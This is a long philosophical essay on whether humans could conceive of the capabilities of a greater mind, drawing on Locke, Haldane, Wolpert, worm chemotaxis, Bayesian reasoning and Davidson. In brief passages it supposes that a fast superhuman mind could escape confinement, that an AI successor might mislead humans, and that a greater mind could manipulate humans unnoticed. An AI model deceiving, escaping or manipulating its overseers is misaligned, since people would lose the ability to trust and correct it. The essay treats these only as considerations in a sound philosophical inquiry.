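# Reasoning about a capability one cannot conceive: the limits of imagination when judging a greater intelligence

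## What it means to be unable to conceive of a capability

A mind can lack the concepts needed to think about something and be unable to acquire them even with patient teaching. This is different from not yet having found an answer. Whether humans are in this position with respect to some part of reality, and what they could then reasonably believe about it, is an old problem in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. More recent writing on artificial intelligence applies the problem to a mind that people would have built but could not comprehend.

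In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke suggested that other parts of the universe may hold intelligent beings whose faculties humans know as little about as "a worm shut up in one drawer of a cabinet" knows of a man's senses or understanding. The comparison rests on his view that simple ideas, such as the smell of a rose, reach the mind only through the senses or through reflection on its own workings. The mind can combine simple ideas almost without end but cannot make a new one, and Locke challenges anyone who doubts this to imagine a taste that has never touched their palate. If people had only four senses, whatever the fifth reveals would be as far from their thoughts as the objects of a sixth, seventh or eighth sense are from ours. Locke thought it "a great presumption" to deny that other creatures have such senses. He expected them because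 of the size and variety of the world and, behind that, the wisdom and power of its Maker. Without the theology, there is less reason to believe such senses exist, though his warning against denying them still applies.

In *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) suspected that the universe is stranger than anyone now supposes, and also "queerer than we can suppose". It is unclear whether he meant a permanent limit. The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, doubts it, because the same essay predicts that people will one day look at existence from the point of view of non-human minds. But Haldane also speaks of things that no philosophy can dream of, which suggests a permanent limit. Perhaps he had not settled the matter. The difference is important because some concepts are out of reach only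 until they are taught. Euclid could not have framed a question about the zeros of a complex function, but a good teacher could have got him there. In the strict sense, something is *inconceivable* to a mind only if the mind, while it remains that kind of mind, cannot form the concepts however much anyone teaches it. Haldane's prediction is compatible with such a limit, since the people who one day take up a non-human point of view may have had to alter their own minds to do it.

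We can also conceive of things we cannot picture. Haldane points out that we can think clearly about a parsec, the astronomers' unit of a little over three light years, though nobody can picture one. Failing to picture something is therefore very weak evidence that it is inconceivable.

### Four kinds of ignorance

The Riemann hypothesis was an ordinary unanswered question for 167 years. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points at which a particular function equals zero all lie on one line, a claim with consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians understood the claim and knew what would count as a proof, but they didn't have one.

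Other questions are as easy to understand but have answers that nobody will ever get. For example, Wolpert asks how many cells there were in Bob, a dinosaur that lived in 90 million BC on the spot where Wolpert's house now stands. Anyone who knows what a cell is can understand the question and see that it has a numerical answer. But the evidence is out of reach, and a cleverer person couldn't answer the question either without some way of recovering it.

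A different case is an answer that someone can state but nobody can follow. The Riemann hypothesis came closer to this in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is too much for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments himself, and that researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow. It would therefore be rash to conclude that humans will never be able to follow the proof.

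Haldane invented a purer case. His philosophical barnacles live fixed to a rock and count as real only what their arms can reach. They call anything they see farther away a "vision". Some of them compare the directions in which several neighbours see the same vision, and from these they calculate a third coordinate, which they call distance. When the distance is zero, the vision coincides with something they can touch. Yet they agree that nobody can imagine a three-dimensional world, and a negative distance seems contradictory to them because it would put an object beyond the rock's surface, where they believe space ends. They have a correct theory of depth and use it properly, but they have no grasp of depth itself.

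The last kind of ignorance is the inability to frame the question. If Locke's people with four senses lack sight, they cannot even wonder what colour a rose is. Wolpert uses a simpler organism as his example, the single-celled paramecium, which cannot form the idea of a question at all.

The problem of the inconceivable concerns only answers that a mind could never follow and questions that it could never frame. Wolpert notes that what people cannot conceive of is a strictly smaller set than what they cannot know. Bob's cell count, for example, is something people can conceive of but cannot know. Wolpert also excludes the impossibility results of mathematical logic, because anyone who can prove that a piece of knowledge is unobtainable can evidently conceive of having it. One such result is Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements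 it can neither prove nor refute.

People can notice a question they cannot answer, but not one they cannot frame. If all humans had always lacked sight, they would not notice that colour was missing, and it would not appear on a list of everything that puzzled them. The length of humanity's actual list of open problems is therefore poor evidence that either much or little is missing from it.

### Judging that something exists and judging what it is like

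Locke mentions a blind man who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. The man was right that other people perceived something he did not, but he was in no position to judge what it was like, and his guess was a bad one. Locke makes the same distinction when he discusses unknown senses. He holds that no human can imagine what a further sense would reveal, but that it would be presumptuous to deny that some creature has one. These claims are consistent because evidence that a sense exists need not reveal anything about its nature.

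Some would say that asking whether such a thing exists is idle too. If nobody could ever conceive of it, nothing could count for or against it, and by Occam's razor (the advice to assume no more than the evidence requires) we should reject it, as we reject ghosts. Wolpert replies that something beyond human conception may still have effects that humans observe. A mind with more concepts might see quite differently some of what physicists now attribute to chance or accept as the arbitrary values of nature's constants. Wolpert offers no case in which this holds, but the possibility is enough to show that the question need not be idle, because there could be evidence for something that has effects.

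Knowledge of a thing's nature also comes in degrees. A person blind from birth can learn that scarlet is closer to orange than to green and that it shows up well at a distance. They can also pick up false beliefs about it, such as that bulls dislike it. None of this gives them the sighted person's knowledge of what scarlet looks like. Haldane's barnacles are in much the same position with depth.

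It also matters whether the thing out of reach is a concept, an ability or a goal, because one can be out of reach when another is not. Haldane imagines a creature that senses vibrations over seventy octaves, from one per second up to gamma rays, and can separate a mixture of them as a musician hears the notes in a chord. It could distinguish any two chemical substances by the radiation each absorbs, and tell an object's temperature from the radiation it gives off. People can easily describe this ability, and they have instruments that can do some of the same things. The creature's concepts are much harder to grasp, as it would start from something like colour and arrive at shape only by laborious deduction.

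With goals, the difficulty may be in seeing why anyone would want them. Haldane remarks that adults can only dimly guess at the values of a humanity without sexual instincts. A small child has the reverse difficulty. It can report that adults fall in love, and even predict much of their behaviour from that fact, with no notion of the attraction. In the Riemann proof, by contrast, everyone understood the aim and the result, but the reader could not follow the steps between them. So an argument that humans could not conceive of a greater mind's methods does not establish that they could not conceive of its goals, and the converse inference also fails.

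### Faster minds and better minds

A mind "far above one's own" could be either of two quite different things. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the name "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is like a human one but faster. Even a mind of this kind could be hard to confine. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly; given years of one's own time, one would surely find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what more, so he used an analogy, asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

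The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it need not be any better at the tasks they can do. Bostrom also describes a collective form, made up of many smaller intellects working together. The guide compares these forms to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

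Only a mind that differs from a human one in quality could produce questions that no human can frame. A mind that differs only in speed has thoughts that a human could also have, given enough time. At a million times human speed, it would get through a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. It could produce answers that nobody would live long enough to follow, but each step would be of a familiar kind. Part of the trouble with the Riemann proof is likewise its length. A reader who gave every line ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would need about sixteen years to finish it.

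Bostrom's evidence that minds can differ in quality comes from below the human level and from gaps within it. Other animals lack complex language and most long-range planning, and it is not obvious that extra speed or greater numbers would supply them. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but do normally at most other things, so general intelligence is evidently not enough for every talent, and particular talents need particular equipment. There could therefore be talents for which no human has the equipment, but this inference goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has yet examined a mind known to stand above humans as humans stand above dogs. The guide also concedes that it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by some factor would mean.

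The two forms may also be connected. Bostrom argues that each kind of superintelligence could in time build the others. A dog that thought faster would presumably still have a dog's mind, but a human who thought faster might build a mind of better quality. Even then, the human might not share that mind's concepts.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

Claims about minds of this kind can rarely be proved, and the dispute is mostly over how confident anyone should be. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0 in a claim is certain that it is false, someone with a credence of 1 is certain that it is true, and someone with a credence of 0.5 considers it equally likely to be true or false.

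Bayes' rule governs how a credence should change when evidence comes in. Write H for a hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of getting that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

The left-hand side is the credence in H after seeing the evidence, and P(H) is the credence beforehand. How much the credence changes depends mostly on how probable the evidence is if H is true compared with if H is false.

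In a hypothetical village, everyone has been blind from birth and no one has heard of sight. A traveller arrives and claims to have an extra sense, and the villagers give this claim a credence of 0.01. To test it, someone across the courtyard tosses a coin and silently raises the left arm for heads or the right arm for tails, and the traveller has to say which. A traveller with the sense would always be right, while one who was guessing would be right half the time. One correct answer therefore raises the villagers' credence to only 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 0.02. A guesser would give ten correct answers in a row once in 1,024 attempts, so a run of ten raises the credence to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 ÷ 1,024), or about 0.91. The villagers then have good reason to believe that the sense exists, even though they know almost nothing about what it is like to have it.

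Suppose instead that the traveller had offered no test and had simply described sunsets. The villagers would have understood none of it, whether the traveller was truthful or a fluent fraud. If incomprehensible talk is equally probable from both, the credence stays at 0.01. Failing to understand someone is evidence of that person's superior powers only to the extent that the failure is more likely if the person has those powers than if they don't.

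The figure of 0.91 also depends on the assumption that a traveller without the sense could only guess. A confederate in the courtyard who coughed for heads would also make ten correct answers possible. If the villagers had initially given this possibility a credence of 0.05, taken from the share they gave to guessing, then after the ten correct answers their credence would be about 0.82 in the confederate and about 0.16 in the further sense.

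## The argument from simpler organisms: what a worm's ignorance of calculus shows

Nobody has yet identified a being with a concept that humans cannot form, so people who believe in such concepts usually argue from simpler animals, which lack concepts that humans have. In a letter to the botanist Asa Gray on 22 May 1860, Charles Darwin wrote that he felt the question of whether the universe shows signs of design was too deep for the human intellect, and added, "A dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton." The blog Wait But Why (2015) applies the same reasoning to machines. It argues that a chimpanzee can never understand that skyscrapers can be built, so a machine as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees could do things that no human would ever comprehend, even if the machine tried to explain them.

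A worm is a better example than a dog or a chimpanzee, whose concepts are hard to identify exactly. The worm steers by a quantity from calculus, and researchers know in some detail how it does this.

### How a worm finds its way

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. It crawls towards some chemicals and away from others. Pierce-Shimomura, Morse and Lockery studied how it does this in *The fundamental role of pirouettes in Caenorhabditis elegans chemotaxis* (1999). They recorded the position, speed and turning rate of single worms in gradients of ammonium chloride or biotin, both of which attract the worms. The worms alternated between smooth stretches, called runs, and bursts of frequent turning, called pirouettes.

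If C is the concentration of the chemical around the worm and t is time, the rate at which C changes is the derivative dC/dt, the basic notion of calculus. It is positive while C rises and negative while C falls. Pirouettes were most likely when dC/dt was negative, and their timing was unrelated to C itself. So a worm tends to keep going when the salt around it is weak but getting stronger, and to turn when the salt is strong but getting weaker. When Pierce-Shimomura and colleagues simulated a point that followed only this rule, it also moved up the gradient.

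The worm gets this rate from a pair of taste neurons called ASE. Thiele, Faumont and Lockery (2009), in *The Neural Network for Chemotaxis to Tastants in Caenorhabditis elegans*, call the left one an "on-cell" and the right one an "off-cell". According to the review *Chemosensory signal transduction in Caenorhabditis elegans*, later recordings confirmed that the left neuron responds when salt increases and the right one when it decreases. Both respond briefly, when the change begins. Lockery's team also altered these neurons so that capsaicin, the hot ingredient in chile peppers, could activate them. The Sun Journal reported that worms with the altered left neuron then moved straight ahead, as if the taste of food were getting stronger, while those with the altered right neuron turned at random. The University of Oregon, where Lockery worked, called the computation equivalent to taking a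 derivative and compared it to the children's game of "hotter, colder".

The worm also does something like the reverse operation, integration, which adds up changes over time. Tanimoto, Yamazoe-Umemoto and colleagues (2017), in *Calcium dynamics regulating the timing of decision-making in C. elegans*, studied how worms avoid 2-nonanone, an odour that repels them. Across 100 worms, 78.4% of runs began in a direction away from the source, where random choice would give about half. For comparison, 64 worms seeking salt began 59.3% of their runs towards it. Tanimoto and colleagues then blew the odour over freely moving worms in controlled amounts while they recorded from two pairs of neurons. One pair, ASH, became active almost as soon as the odour began to rise, roughly in proportion to dC/dt, and this set off turning. The other pair, AWB, became active slowly as the odour fell, and this suppressed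 turning. Its response, X, fitted the equation

dX/dt = k × (−dC/dt) − X ÷ τ

Here k is the neuron's sensitivity and τ is the time over which earlier input leaks away, found to be 20 to 28 seconds. If the odour starts to fall at a steady rate r, the solution is X = k × r × τ × (1 − e^(−t/τ)), so the response takes τ seconds to reach 63% of its final level. A momentary dip in the odour therefore does not start a run. This is useful because the worm can cause such dips by swinging its own head, and simulated worms that used only the derivative at this step chose their directions significantly worse. The adding-up seems to happen inside the AWB cells themselves, since it persisted despite mutations that block most signalling between neurons.

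Worms also appear to steer when they turn, though biologists used to assume that each single turn went in a random direction. Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, paired the worms' real headings with turns drawn at random from the same recording. The worms' real turns improved their headings significantly more often than these random ones did, and worms that were further off course made larger turns. Hiroki, Yoshitane and colleagues (2022), in *Molecular encoding and synaptic decoding of context during salt chemotaxis*, found a kind of memory in the right ASE neuron, where a chemical change records the difference between the salt level the worm has experienced before and the level it senses now.

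### What the worm lacks

So the worm has the derivative, or at least a serviceable approximation to one, but can use a rate of change only to steer. A person who has the concept can see what a fading smell and a cooling cup of tea have in common, ask how fast the rate itself is changing, and get the answer wrong. Nothing in the experiments requires an ability of this kind, and it is hard to see how 302 neurons could support it. The conclusion that the worm lacks it is an inference from behaviour and anatomy, but a safe one. Steering by a rate of change does not even require neurons. *Concerted pulsatile and graded neural dynamics enables efficient chemotaxis in C. elegans* points out that single cells also climb chemical gradients by turning more when conditions worsen.

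Larger animals show the same gap between using mathematics and having it. Pennings (2003), in *Do Dogs Know Calculus?*, threw a ball into Lake Michigan for his corgi, Elvis, who could run along the beach at 6.40 metres per second but swim at only 0.910. The quickest route is to run part of the way and then swim diagonally. If the ball is x metres from the shore, the dog should enter the water y metres before drawing level with it, where

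y = x ÷ (√(r/s + 1) × √(r/s − 1))

with r the running speed and s the swimming speed. For Elvis this gives y = 0.144x. In 35 recorded throws he entered the water at about 0.17x on average, which for a ball ten metres out would cost him less than a hundredth of a second. Pennings did no statistical analysis, and left out a couple of throws after which Elvis simply jumped in and swam. He also confessed that Elvis "does not know calculus" and suggested that natural selection might explain the dog's good judgement.

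According to the Sun Journal, Lockery says that human brains do calculus similar to a worm's all the time without our noticing, for example to tell whether the smell from a pizzeria is getting stronger. People must have done this for many thousands of years before Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus in the seventeenth century. They used derivatives without having the concept, but like Euclid, they could have learned it from a teacher, so using a derivative unknowingly doesn't by itself make the concept unlearnable. Calculus is inconceivable to a worm in the strict sense because a worm could not learn it even with a teacher.

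A worm finds salt and avoids bad smells without knowing any calculus, and nothing that goes wrong in its life shows that calculus is missing. If a mind can do everything it normally does while lacking something so basic, then the success of human science at the tasks humans set for it is weak evidence that human concepts are complete.

### Wolpert's case from evolution

Wolpert, who revised his essay in 2024, goes further and argues that humans almost certainly do lack concepts of this kind. He begins by noting that abstract intelligence is rare among animals, while eyes, immune defences and the ability to pick one voice out of a noisy party are common, even though they need very complicated machinery. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the drawbacks of high intelligence usually outweigh its benefits. Weight for weight, only the heart and the liver use more energy than the brain.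 Humans should then have evolved little more intelligence than they needed to live as social omnivores in African forest and savanna. If fully understanding reality takes an ability that did not help anyone survive there, and that was not a by-product of one that did, then humans do not have it.

That last step is hard to fault, but it depends on how far by-products reach. Humans developed quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together, though nobody on the savanna needed it. Wolpert acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that tools and culture stretched the original human abilities, each advance making the next one easier, perhaps without ever adding a new kind of ability. The apparent chasm between hunting and physics would then be a "small divot" compared with everything that stays out of reach. He may be right, but since by-products have already extended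 from hunting to quarks, we can't infer their limit from what hunters needed.

Wolpert's next argument is statistical. Every other species that has ever lived lacks some ability needed to grasp physical reality in full, because none of them can understand all of human science. We cannot tell whether humans also lack such an ability. As an admittedly crude estimate, Wolpert proposes treating humans as the next case in the series and applying Laplace's rule of succession.

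Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule in the eighteenth century, while considering how likely it is that the sun will rise tomorrow. Assume that each species has the same unknown probability p of being deficient, and that at the outset every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n species, all of them deficient, the probability that the next one is deficient too is

∫ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫ pⁿ dp = [1 ÷ (n + 2)] ÷ [1 ÷ (n + 1)] = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

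with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Eight deficient species would give 9/10. Wolpert speaks of billions of species, and a single billion gives 1,000,000,001 ÷ 1,000,000,002, which falls short of certainty by about one part in a billion.

### Why the rule of succession fails here

The rule works when the next case is, as far as anyone knows, like the earlier ones, as when someone draws balls from an urn without looking. Humans differ from the earlier cases because they did the scoring and used their own science as the standard.

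If the tallest of 1,000 soldiers chalks a line on a wall at the limit of his reach, none of the other 999 can touch it, so none of them can touch the ceiling, which is at least as high. If he then applies Laplace's rule to himself, he gets a probability of 1,000 ÷ 1,001 that he cannot touch the ceiling either. But the other soldiers would have failed whether the ceiling was level with his fingertips or a mile above them.

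By Bayes' rule, the fact that every other species falls short of human science should not change our credence that humans lack some concept needed to understand reality. The other species would fall short whether or not humans lack such a concept, so the evidence is equally probable either way. The number of species makes no difference, because even a billion such observations would not favour either side.

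One could reply that the record at least shows how rare a complete mind must be. It does, but it shows equally that minds able to do science at all are rare, and humans are already known to be one of those. What we want to know is what share of science-making species are complete, which is

P(complete) ÷ P(makes science)

If one species in a billion makes science and one in a billion is complete, then all science-making species are complete. If only one in a trillion is complete, then one in a thousand science-making species is. We can learn from other animals that both numbers are small, but not what their ratio is.

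Laplace's rule, applied in the same way to the same data, would also make it overwhelmingly likely that humans cannot do human science, since no other species can. We know independently that this conclusion is wrong. The main fault lies in who set the standard. A lesser problem is that species inherit their brains from common ancestors, so they are far from a billion separate trials. Correcting for that would only reduce n, and the rule would still give 0.95 with n at 20.

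### Trends, pheromones and questions

Wolpert also says that, outside the mass extinctions, the range of cognitive abilities across all species has never shrunk, and the highest intelligence of any species has grown. If these trends continue, future organisms will be more intelligent and have new kinds of ability. He expects some of this to come from mergers like those in which single cells formed many-celled bodies and individuals formed societies.

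He offers no measurements and says the result should hold however one defines a kind of ability. Even if it holds, a new ability is not necessarily inconceivable. Haldane's creature that could sense seventy octaves of vibration would have a new kind of ability, and humans can describe what it does perfectly well. The trend makes it likely that something will one day surpass humans, but it doesn't show whether humans could follow an explanation of how.

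Wolpert also argues from the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite string of such statements. Human language has the same form. People developed language for purposes like swapping stories after a hunt, and Wolpert finds it suspicious that the same tool should be just what is needed to describe all of reality. He sees another warning in category theory, a branch of mathematics that reduces almost all the others to objects and the arrows between them. This simplicity might reflect the simplicity of the people who made mathematics, though mathematicians tend to admire it as a fact about mathematics itself.

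He imagines an ant that can describe the world only in terms of pheromone trails and other chemical signals. Its theory could account for everything an ant can detect, and the ant might think itself lucky to have exactly the abilities needed to describe the universe. Human physics may likewise seem so effective because humans apply it only to what they can conceive of.

The ant is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a theory covering everything they can detect must cover everything. It is weaker evidence that human theories leave something out. Mathematicians write their work down to show it to one another, so mathematics would be about as likely to have the form of language whether or not reality went beyond it.

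Wolpert's paramecium navigates by sensing chemicals and cannot form the idea of a question. He mainly wants to know whether humans, in the same way, are forever unable to conceive of some tools of thought as fundamental as question and answer, which would be a more basic lack than a missing theory. If so, asking questions, as he does throughout his essay, may be nearly irrelevant to understanding reality, much as sensing chemical flows is. He concedes that his argument, a finite string of English symbols, applies to itself and that something outside its reach might refute it. But he points out that mathematicians still trust their theorems even though, as Gödel showed, they cannot prove from within their system that it is free of contradiction. A bare possibility of error is therefore no reason to drop an argument. That is fair, but a bare possibility that humans lack some fundamental tool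 is equally little reason to think that they do.

### What the evolutionary argument still supports

Without the rule of succession, the argument is about what credence to start with. Natural selection is not directed toward producing minds that can conceive of everything. The minds it has produced differ greatly in range, and at least some lack things as basic as a question, though nothing in their daily lives shows it. Someone who knew only this, and then heard of one more evolved species, would have no reason to expect its concepts to fit the whole of reality exactly. An exact fit would be a remarkable coincidence unless something about that species explained it.

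Defenders of human completeness hold that a being able to ask questions at all has crossed a threshold that the paramecium has not, and that nothing is beyond its understanding after that. If they are right, the fit between human minds and what there is to understand is no coincidence. Wolpert counters that mathematics describes ever more powerful kinds of computer, each able to solve problems that the less powerful ones cannot. Neither argument rests on worms or ants. The comparison with simpler organisms can make it a serious possibility, and perhaps the more likely one, that there are things no human could conceive, but it cannot justify Wolpert's "almost surely", let alone odds of a billion to one.

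### Could anyone find out?

A sceptic may object that all of this is empty because nobody could ever test it. Wolpert replies that unconceived things might have effects humans observe. This shows only that evidence is possible, but he also suggests where to look for it and lists six reasons to think that an answer can be found.

Two of the six involve extending human abilities. Engineers might build a computer that can do what no ordinary computer can, however long it runs, or people might extend their own minds with external tools and brain implants. Two more involve consulting other intelligences. Humans might learn to talk with whales, or with forests if trees communicate as some people suspect, or they might find extraterrestrials and put the question to what he calls a "cosmic Stack Exchange". The last two involve successors, either organisms that people design or artificial intelligences.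 He expects such successors within 50 to 100 years and supposes that humans will die out soon afterwards. One of humanity's last acts could be to ask its successors whether there was anything humans could never have conceived of.

Whales are not a promising source, because Wolpert concludes earlier in the essay that no other species on Earth has a science as sophisticated as the human one. His reason is that none has transformed the planet, though he allows that whales might lack only the hands to do so. His example for artificial intelligence doesn't quite fit the question either. He describes networks of AI systems that make agreements through "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Such programs can encode any computation, so there is no general method for working out in advance what the network will do. But people can easily conceive of that question and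 its answer. Wolpert sets aside other impossibility results for this reason, so by his own standard he should set this one aside too.

Asking a more capable successor is a better idea, although a "no" would mean only that the successor knew of nothing beyond human conception, and it might have blind spots of its own. A "yes" would be more informative, but humans could not check it by understanding the thing in question. Like the blind villagers, they would have to look for results that would be improbable if the claim were false. They would also need to rule out the equivalent of a confederate in the courtyard, such as a successor that used ordinary concepts very fast, or one that had a reason to mislead them. Even a long run of successes might show only that the successor was better at things humans can conceive of. Evidence for a difference in concepts would have to include something like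 the successor's persistent failure to teach humans its methods, despite honest effort and plenty of time.

That would be difficult and the result would never be certain, but it would still be evidence. Wolpert goes too far when he says that humans can never definitively answer either yes or no, and concludes that the matter cannot be settled on current reasoning. Few questions about the world are settled definitively in that sense. The charge of emptiness fails if some observation could change how confident a reasonable person is, and a successor's performance could do that.

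### Why the analogy says so little about what is missing

People can say exactly what the worm lacks because they have calculus. They can compare the activity of its neurons with dC/dt, the rate at which salt concentration changes, and list the uses of a derivative that the worm never makes. Someone who knew only that the salt was getting stronger or weaker would have nothing to suggest the idea of a function, or that the same mathematics describes the orbits of planets. If humans also lack some concepts, they are in the worm's position with respect to them. The analogy illustrates how humans might relate to such a concept, but gives no hint of what it would be.

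Wolpert tries to go further by considering a mathematics with infinitely long proofs, or one whose proofs are continuous curves instead of sequences of sentences. But he admits that mathematicians define and study such things in ordinary finite sentences, so these examples can at most point towards what he is after. He then imagines a mathematics two giant steps beyond anything we can formulate, and says he has "no idea" what he means by it. Conitzer meets the same obstacle when he writes about superintelligent AI. No human can give an example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of, so he uses the analogy of ants trying to align humans instead.

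The size of the gap is just as uncertain. Wait But Why describes a staircase of intelligence on which a machine only two steps above humans is as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees. This comparison assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale, that the scale continues above humans, and that equal distances on it always have equal effects. Our knowledge of chimpanzees does not establish any of these assumptions. It is possible that chimpanzees lack the idea of building a skyscraper and that no idea is beyond humans in quite the same way.

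The analogy also doesn't show whether a missing concept would matter in practice. Sometimes it does. Tanimoto and colleagues made worms' AWB neurons sensitive to blue light. When they shone the light, the worms turned less, as they do when a bad smell is fading, although there was no smell. People who understood the mechanism could trigger it from outside, and the worms could not tell the light from a change in the air. A mind with concepts that humans lack might be able to influence humans in a comparable way, but those concepts might equally concern parts of reality that never affect human life.

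## Whether the idea of something no human could conceive makes sense

Wolpert could not explain what he meant by a mathematics two giant steps beyond ours, and some philosophers would say the phrase has no meaning. In their view, "something no human could ever conceive" is grammatical but meaningless, like "north of the North Pole", so there is no point in asking how likely such things are to exist.

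### Berkeley's tree

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley gave an early argument of this kind in *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713). Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, offers to give up his whole case if Hylas can conceive of an object existing outside every mind. Hylas thinks this is easy and imagines a tree that nobody perceives or thinks about. Philonous replies that Hylas himself is thinking about the tree and that it is a contradiction to conceive of an unconceived thing, and Hylas concedes.

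He shouldn't have. "I conceive of something unconceived" can mean either of these:

(a) I conceive that there is something nobody conceives of.

(b) There is something that I conceive of and that nobody conceives of.

If C(x) means "someone conceives of x", then (b) is contradictory, because it requires an x for which both C(x) and not-C(x) are true. But (a) requires no particular x. A police officer can be certain that somebody in a crowd stole a wallet without suspecting anyone in particular, and Hylas can likewise think that there are trees nobody has thought of without having one of them in mind.

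Berkeley's theory of thought makes his mistake easier to understand. He held that to think of something is to have an idea of it, and that ideas, like pictures, are always of particular things. If that were right, Hylas could think of a lonely tree only by picturing one. But people can think about things they cannot picture, such as Haldane's parsec.

### Knowing that there are examples without having one

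A person can reasonably believe in inconceivable things without being able to name one, as an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher shows. Assuming that humanity will not last forever, people will make only a finite number of statements. There are infinitely many facts, since there is at least one about every whole number. So there must be facts that nobody will ever state, but nobody can give an example, because giving one would mean stating it. In *Unknowability* (2009), Rescher calls descriptions like "a fact nobody will ever state" "vagrant predicates". We can know that they apply to something but cannot identify anything they apply to.

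Still, somebody could have stated any of Rescher's facts. He compares them to musical chairs, where someone must be left standing although any player could have had a seat. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Hofweber (2018) discusses a similar case, an object that nobody ever thinks about. People could think that nobody ever thinks about this object, but the thought would be false if anyone had it.

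A more ambitious argument is based on possible sentences rather than actual statements. Every English sentence is a finite string of letters and punctuation, so one could in principle put all possible sentences in a single endless list, shortest first. Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include all the real numbers, which are the numbers that can be written as decimals, including decimals that never end. But for every real number r, there is a separate fact that r is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences, even counting sentences nobody will ever utter.

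Hofweber does not think this reveals a deep limit, because the speaker lacks only a name for each number. Anyone who knows what a real number is already has the concepts involved. He therefore calls a fact *ineffable* only if humans could not represent it in thought or language even with unlimited time and memory, and even with help in referring to any object they liked. A creature that could represent such a fact and had mastered our language would still be unable to communicate it to us. This is close to the strict sense of "inconceivable", in which no amount of teaching would help. Rescher's point makes it reasonable to believe in such facts without an example, but we still need some other argument for believing in them.

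### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

The American philosopher Donald Davidson had a much better argument than Berkeley's. Some writers have held that different cultures or scientific eras have conceptual schemes, or systems of concepts for making sense of experience, that are too different to compare. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) treats a scheme as a language, or as a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language that nobody could translate into ours.

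It is hard to say what would count as evidence that such a language existed. Suppose that visitors from another planet make elaborate noises at one another that linguists cannot interpret. The linguists then seem to have no better reason to call the noises speech than to call them humming. To treat the noises as speech, the linguists would have to credit the visitors with complicated beliefs and intentions, and Davidson doubts that anyone could do this without translating what the visitors said. Relying on another translator would not help. If a Saturnian, whose language we could translate, told us that he was translating Plutonian, which we could not translate, Davidson says we should wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

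Davidson accepts that simply defining a language as something we can translate would be unsatisfactory, so he considers two other ways to recognise one. The first is that a language is whatever organises reality. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so anyone who says that the aliens organise reality differently must already be able to pick out the things they are arranging. The second is that a language is whatever fits experience. Davidson argues that saying a theory fits all possible evidence just means that it is true, so an alien scheme would be "largely true but not translatable".

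He denies that we understand truth well enough, apart from translation, for this to mean anything. He relies on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski laid down for any satisfactory theory of truth. A theory for German, written in English, must yield a line like this for every German sentence:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

Tarski's condition requires a theory of truth to entail, for every sentence of a language, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white," where the words on the right translate the German sentence on the left. Davidson thinks this condition captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth, and nobody could write the right-hand side for a sentence that nobody could translate.

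His argument about evidence is persuasive against a total failure of translation, but the possibility Locke raised does not require one, since a greater mind might share most of our concepts and have others besides. Suppose linguists learn to translate what the visitors say about food, weather and stones, but not what they say while building their engines. The engines work, though nobody on Earth can explain them, and the engines fail whenever someone prevents the visitors from talking. It would then be reasonable to think the untranslated talk also meant something.

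Davidson allows that we can make sense of translation failing in one area when the rest goes well. But he argues that even then no evidence could force us to conclude that the visitors differed from us in their concepts and not just in their beliefs. Evidence could still make that conclusion likely without forcing it. If the visitors merely held a strange belief about engines, they could presumably tell us what it was, even if we thought it absurd. So if they had learned our language and spent years trying to explain without success, a difference in concepts would become the more likely explanation.

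### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that it makes sense to speak of things no human could conceive. At first sight, he wrote, it seems "crazily self-important" to think that our capacity for thought limits what the universe contains. He took his opponents to be arguing that we can apply general ideas such as existence and truth only to the kinds of things we have more specific ideas of. If so, we could not use the word "something" to talk about what lies beyond all our other concepts.

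Nagel's reply starts from people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. He imagines a whole species of such people, whose language translates into part of ours. The equations would still describe their world, even if the rest of us had never existed. Nagel then imagines beings who are to us as we are to this species. They could truly say that there are things we cannot conceive of, and that would still be true if they had never existed.

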